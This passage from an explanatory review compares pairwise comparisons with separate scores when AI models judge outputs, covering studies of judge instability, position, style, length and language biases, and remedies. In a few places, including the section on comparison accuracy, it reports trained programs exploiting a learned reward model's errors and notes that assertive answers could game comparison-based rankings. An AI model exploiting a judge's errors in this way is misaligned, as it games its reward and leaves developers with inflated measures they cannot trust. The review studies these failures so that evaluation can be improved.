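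Their remedy is to have a model compare every pair of images in the group and to use each image's win rate as its reward. They tested it on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, with eight images per request. The table shows how well the images matched their requests on two benchmarks:

| Training signal | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 61.30 | 48.17 |
| Scores from HPSv2 | 58.77 | 46.77 |
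| Scores from HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 49.18 |
| Scores from UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 50.20 |
| Comparisons | 69.46 | 51.85 |

The gain was much larger on UniGenBench, which Wang and his co-authors built, than on T2I-CompBench. Training on comparisons also gave the best results on three measures of image quality that none of the training had used.

However, Pref-GRPO can still magnify trivial differences, because it standardizes win rates too. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the images are nearly identical or very different. If the images are equally good and the verdicts are random, some will still win more often by chance, and training will reward them. Comparisons help here only if they rank images correctly more often than the scores do.

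The comparisons may well have been right more often than the scores in this experiment, but the model that compared the images was not one of the models that scored them, so the gain could come from a better judge. A cleaner test would have used the same model for comparing and scoring, and also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the standardized scores would only slow the damage, because training would still reward unreliable increases in score.

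*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a related test with error-free signals. Programs learned four simulated control tasks, either from true scores with GRPO or from comparisons derived from those scores. The two methods did not differ significantly on any task, but only one task had results precise enough to show that the methods were equivalent. This suggests that switching to comparisons does little when the scores are already accurate.

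### Verdicts that change on repetition

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this with 29 pairs of answers that he chose to be close in quality. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

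On average, 13.6 percent of the comparisons differed from the most common verdict for their pair. Most of this variation came from a minority of pairs. The median rate per pair was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, and roughly a third of the pairs got the same verdict all 50 times. But 8 of the 29 pairs had rates above 20 percent with each judge, and one pair reached 56 percent. A rate above 50 percent was possible because the judges could also answer "tie".

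The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can amplify differences that are weak or don't exist.

The small gaps are poor evidence for this conclusion. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and scores bunched at the top of a scale can hide real differences.

Unstable comparisons also don't show that scores would do better. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. One score per answer would then put two answers in the same order as their 50-score averages about 59 percent of the time if the true average gap is 0.19, and about 66 percent if it is 0.36. By contrast, single comparisons matched their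 own majority about 86 percent of the time.

This calculation is rough because the gaps and the noise varied between pairs. It measures only consistency, because the study had no independent standard of which answer was better. Yagubyan's data still show that a single comparison of two good answers is often unreliable.

### Direct tests of scores and comparisons

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested both methods against reference scores. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored four answers to each of 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Its scores, from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation came from differences between requests, some of which got poor answers from every chatbot. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing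 the answer with the highest score achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

Landesberg illustrates the problem with four answers whose true values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and its expected value is about 0.74. The judge can still look accurate overall if it gives low scores to the answers to a harder request.

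He then had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs and checked its choices against the order of its separate scores for the same answers. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* includes a similar test in which two Gemini models judged written descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's landing attempts. This test had a better standard of truth, because a formula gave the true value of each attempt.

| Judge | Pairs with tied scores | Right when scoring | Right when comparing |
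| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, on chatbots' answers | 60% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on landings | 47% | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, on landings | 50% | 55.3% | 66.0% |

(A tie counts as half right.)

Comparisons did clearly better in both tests. In each test, a single judge gave both kinds of answer, so differences in leniency between judges can't explain the result.

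Most of the advantage of comparing came from breaking ties. GPT-5 could score with any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. When it compared pairs whose scores had tied, it nearly always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. Landesberg's figures imply that these pairs account for roughly four fifths of the gain. When the Gemini models' scores didn't tie, they were right a little over 60 percent of the time, much closer to the success rate for comparisons. The stronger Gemini model compared landings slightly better than the weaker one but scored them worse, because it gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0.

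The two tests therefore show that these judges can detect differences that their scores don't record, but not that viewing two outputs together removes much error from the judgment itself. A developer can't make the scores record those differences just by lengthening the scale, since GPT-5 already had 101 possible scores and didn't use most of them.

The tests also have weaknesses. Landesberg took the reference scores as given, so any errors in them affect his results. His pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which made the overall figures look better. The gains were also less consistent when the judge had to choose the best of four answers on a limited budget. In the landing experiment, the formula withheld its landing bonus from some spacecraft that had stopped moving, because their engines were still firing slightly. Preferring such a landing was reasonable but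 counted as an error.

Qin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models ranked search results better by comparing them than by scoring each one alone. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the average gain on standard ranking measures was more than 10 percent.

### Accuracy as the gap shrinks

GPT-5's comparisons were right 66.3 percent of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1 percent when they were far apart. With the Gemini models, every method's accuracy was close to chance when two landings were nearly equal. When the difference was clear, comparing was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than scoring. This fits the earlier calculation, in which comparing helped most with pairs that were moderately far apart. It only weakly supports the common advice to compare options because they are nearly equal.

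Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual tests of AI judges are misleading because close pairs cause most of the failures but have little effect on the overall ranking. These tests check whether a judge's verdicts change with the order of the two texts, whether they form cycles, and whether they agree with people's verdicts or with the judge's own earlier ones. In a simulation and on two collections of texts that people had rated, the tests only weakly predicted how well a judge ranked the whole set. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting a judge's results separately for close and distant pairs.

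A training experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* supports their argument. Programs learned to land the spacecraft from comparisons, about a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. Some programs also had a *critic*, a network that learns from the comparisons to estimate how well an attempt is going. The table shows their final scores:

| Errors in the comparisons | Without a critic | With a critic |
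| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Random, on any pair | 70 | 259 |
| Concentrated on nearly equal pairs | 258 | 261 |
| Caused by favouring one position | 250 | 263 |

Errors on nearly equal pairs did almost no harm. Random errors, which also reversed verdicts on clearly unequal pairs, ruined training when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this, presumably because it learned from many comparisons, so the random errors averaged out.

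The errors of a real judge did more harm. In another experiment, the spacecraft had to land on the left half of the pad, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ranked its attempts. Before training, the judge preferred a landing on the left to one on the right in 98 percent of pairs. But the program crashed in every attempt throughout training. A program that is just starting to learn nearly always crashes, so the judge was mostly comparing one crash with another. The descriptions it read didn't mention speed, so it couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

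Adding speeds and leg contact to the descriptions raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74 to 78 percent. On similar crashes, its accuracy was still close to guessing, at 53 percent. The program now ended up on the left in 99 percent of the attempts that didn't crash. But it landed in only 27 percent of all attempts, compared with 92 percent when it learned from error-free comparisons.

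The paper links this remaining shortfall to similar crashes. That explanation seems incomplete, because errors on nearly equal pairs did almost no harm in the earlier experiment. The judge also got more than a fifth of the clearly different crashes wrong, and 31 to 40 percent of all comparisons during training. Whatever the cause, a judge can pass a test on the distinction its developers care about and still make many errors on the pairs that training produces.

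A high success rate on comparisons can also hide errors that a program learns to exploit. When a learned model supplied the entire training signal for two simulated robots, the programs improved quickly at first and then got steadily worse. The model's success rate on pairs of situations stayed at about 67 percent throughout, but that rate didn't measure its errors about actions, which the programs were exploiting.

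### Irrelevant features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style, such as a confident tone, sways AI judges more when they compare two answers or when they score each one separately. They recorded which answer judges preferred in pairs of chatbot answers. They then had a language model rewrite each losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judges again.

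The preferred answer changed in about 35 percent of cases when the judges compared answers and in 9 percent when they scored them. The results were almost the same for all three styles. The judges were four open models of very different sizes from the Llama and Qwen families.

Only one answer has the assertive tone, so comparing the two can't cancel the judge's bias towards it. Tone may also stand out more when the judge evaluates both answers together, as sound distortion did with the two CD players.

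The judges' scores may have been steadier partly because they were coarser. In another experiment, both answers followed every formatting instruction, so a tie was correct. The judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave 60 percent of pairs the same score, although most of those pairs differed in quality according to the reference scores. A tendency to give equal scores can therefore look accurate when answers are equally good, even though it also misses real differences.

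Coarseness is only part of the explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. When the worse answer was assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

This task suits scoring unusually well because a judge can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs without seeing another answer. A second answer adds no useful information and may distract the judge. Deciding which of two explanations is clearer is different, because there are no explicit requirements to check. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can do worse than scoring on tasks with such requirements, but it doesn't contradict the results for GPT-5 on ordinary requests.

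A developer could exploit this weakness by making a chatbot's answers more assertive. When Tripathi and colleagues did this with three low-ranked chatbots, the chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on scores.

They also looked for contradictions between verdicts. A large Llama 3 judge preferred answer A to B and B to C but didn't prefer A to C in 7.6 percent of samples, and a small one did this in 10.8 percent. If Brocai and Becker are right, most of these contradictions involve answers of nearly equal quality.

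### Position, length and language

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 pairs. But GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in every pair, and he acknowledges that the result may partly reflect a preference for its own answers.

Judges can favour a position in a list of scores even when they score one text at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave judges a list of five possible scores, each with a description. They varied the order of the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position about 20 percent of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first only 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 28 percent of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no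 preference.

When four chatbots answered the same request, changing the order of the score list changed which answer ranked first for 15 to 41 percent of requests, depending on the judge and the test. A developer who switches from comparisons to scores to avoid position bias may therefore replace it with bias from the order of the score list.

The evidence on length varies with what the judge is given to judge against. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, wordier rewriting changed the outcome of 35 percent of comparisons. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no preference for length when judges marked exam answers against an official standard. Longer answers to the same question got higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but Lin argues from a comparison of the different answer writers that the judges weren't rewarding length itself.

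In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges for language bias, using multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each judge chose between a right answer and a wrong one, so its errors could be measured. When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most of the seven judges tended to favour the English answer whether or not it was correct. The language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question.

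One possible explanation is that judges prefer text they can predict more easily, and models are trained on far more English than Yoruba. The judges' preferences rose with predictability, but the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and language still had an effect after Zhou and colleagues controlled for predictability.

A judge's preference for English is a shared error when both answers are in the same language, so it can't favour either. But judges were also less accurate when both answers were in an African language than when both were in a European one, so removing the bias doesn't fix the judge's weaker grasp of the language. Earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found that scores also favour widely used languages, so scoring the answers separately wouldn't solve the problem.

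### Remedies and their measured effects

Showing each pair in both orders offsets a judge's preference for one position. The landing experiment suggests that training still works well with position errors, which lowered the final score only from 262 to 250. Swapping the order doesn't correct other biases. Tripathi and colleagues combined verdicts from both orders and still found that assertive answers won too often. Zhou and colleagues did the same for every judge except GPT-5.1 and still found a preference for English.

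Repeating a comparison and taking the majority answer reduces random error. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single comparison matched the majority of 50 about 87 percent of the time, the majority of 3 matched it about 90 percent of the time, and the majority of 11 about 95 percent. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90 percent took 15 comparisons. A mistake on these pairs probably does the least harm, so repeating the comparison that many times makes sense only if a small difference matters.

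Developers can also make the model's word choice less random by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs. Repeating one prompt with one judge can't reveal either problem, so some repetitions should use other wordings and other models.

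AI judges seldom declare ties, which limits how much allowing them helps. Tripathi and colleagues' judges almost never called a tie between equally good answers, and GPT-5 did so in only 3.9 percent of comparisons. A developer can instead treat a pair as tied when the verdict changes with the order of the answers, or ask the judge how likely it is that the first answer is better. In Landesberg's tests, these stated probabilities differed from the judge's actual success rate by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 27 for probabilities taken from the model's choice of words.

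Ranking a whole group at once takes fewer requests than comparing every pair. The landing experiment had about 7 descriptions in each group, or roughly 24 pairs. The judge could rank a group in one request, while scoring took about 7. Ranking was also about as accurate as direct comparison, at 64.3 and 65.7 percent for the two Gemini models. Ranking may be riskier when the options include a decoy, since the judge sees them all together.

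Performance also depends on how developers spread a limited number of comparisons over training. In a simulated running task, comparing every pair at one moment in ten kept 99 percent of the final performance with about a tenth of the comparisons. Comparing each attempt with only one other at every moment used slightly more comparisons but kept 81 percent.

A *rubric*, which tells the judge what to look for, can improve separate scores. Lin tested rubrics on exam questions from Taiwan, with six versions of two inexpensive models as judges. He measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers and not from the judges. For 12 of the questions, he removed parts of the rubric and had the same judges mark the same answers again:

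| What the judge received | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Giving the judges the official answer made a large difference, but giving them the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. Judges without the official answer also gave higher marks, by about 7 percent of the total available. With the full rubric, repeated marking and more expensive judges added almost nothing. The judges gave an empty answer sheet zero every time and the official answers 99 percent of full marks on average, so they weren't merely agreeing with one another.

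A judge that scores a student's answer against an official answer is comparing two texts. The official answer is the same for every student, so the scores have a fixed standard that ordinary comparisons lack. This may explain why scores worked so well in Lin's experiment and so badly in Landesberg's, where the judge had nothing to compare each answer with.

Position bias can also affect scores that a judge picks from a list in a rubric. Xu and colleagues averaged ten scores given with the list in different orders and compared the result with ten scores given with the list in one order. Varying the order significantly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and test, and raised the correlation by up to 0.08. Three different orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten.

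Many tasks have no official answer. Six of Lin's questions, mostly free-form writing, had no marking criteria and at most a reference answer. The judges gave nearly every answer to these questions the same mark, with a standard deviation of 4 percent of full marks, compared with 22 to 28 percent for the other questions. The answers may have been similar in quality, but GPT-5 also gave many chatbots' answers the same score, yet could often pick the better of two such answers when it saw them together.
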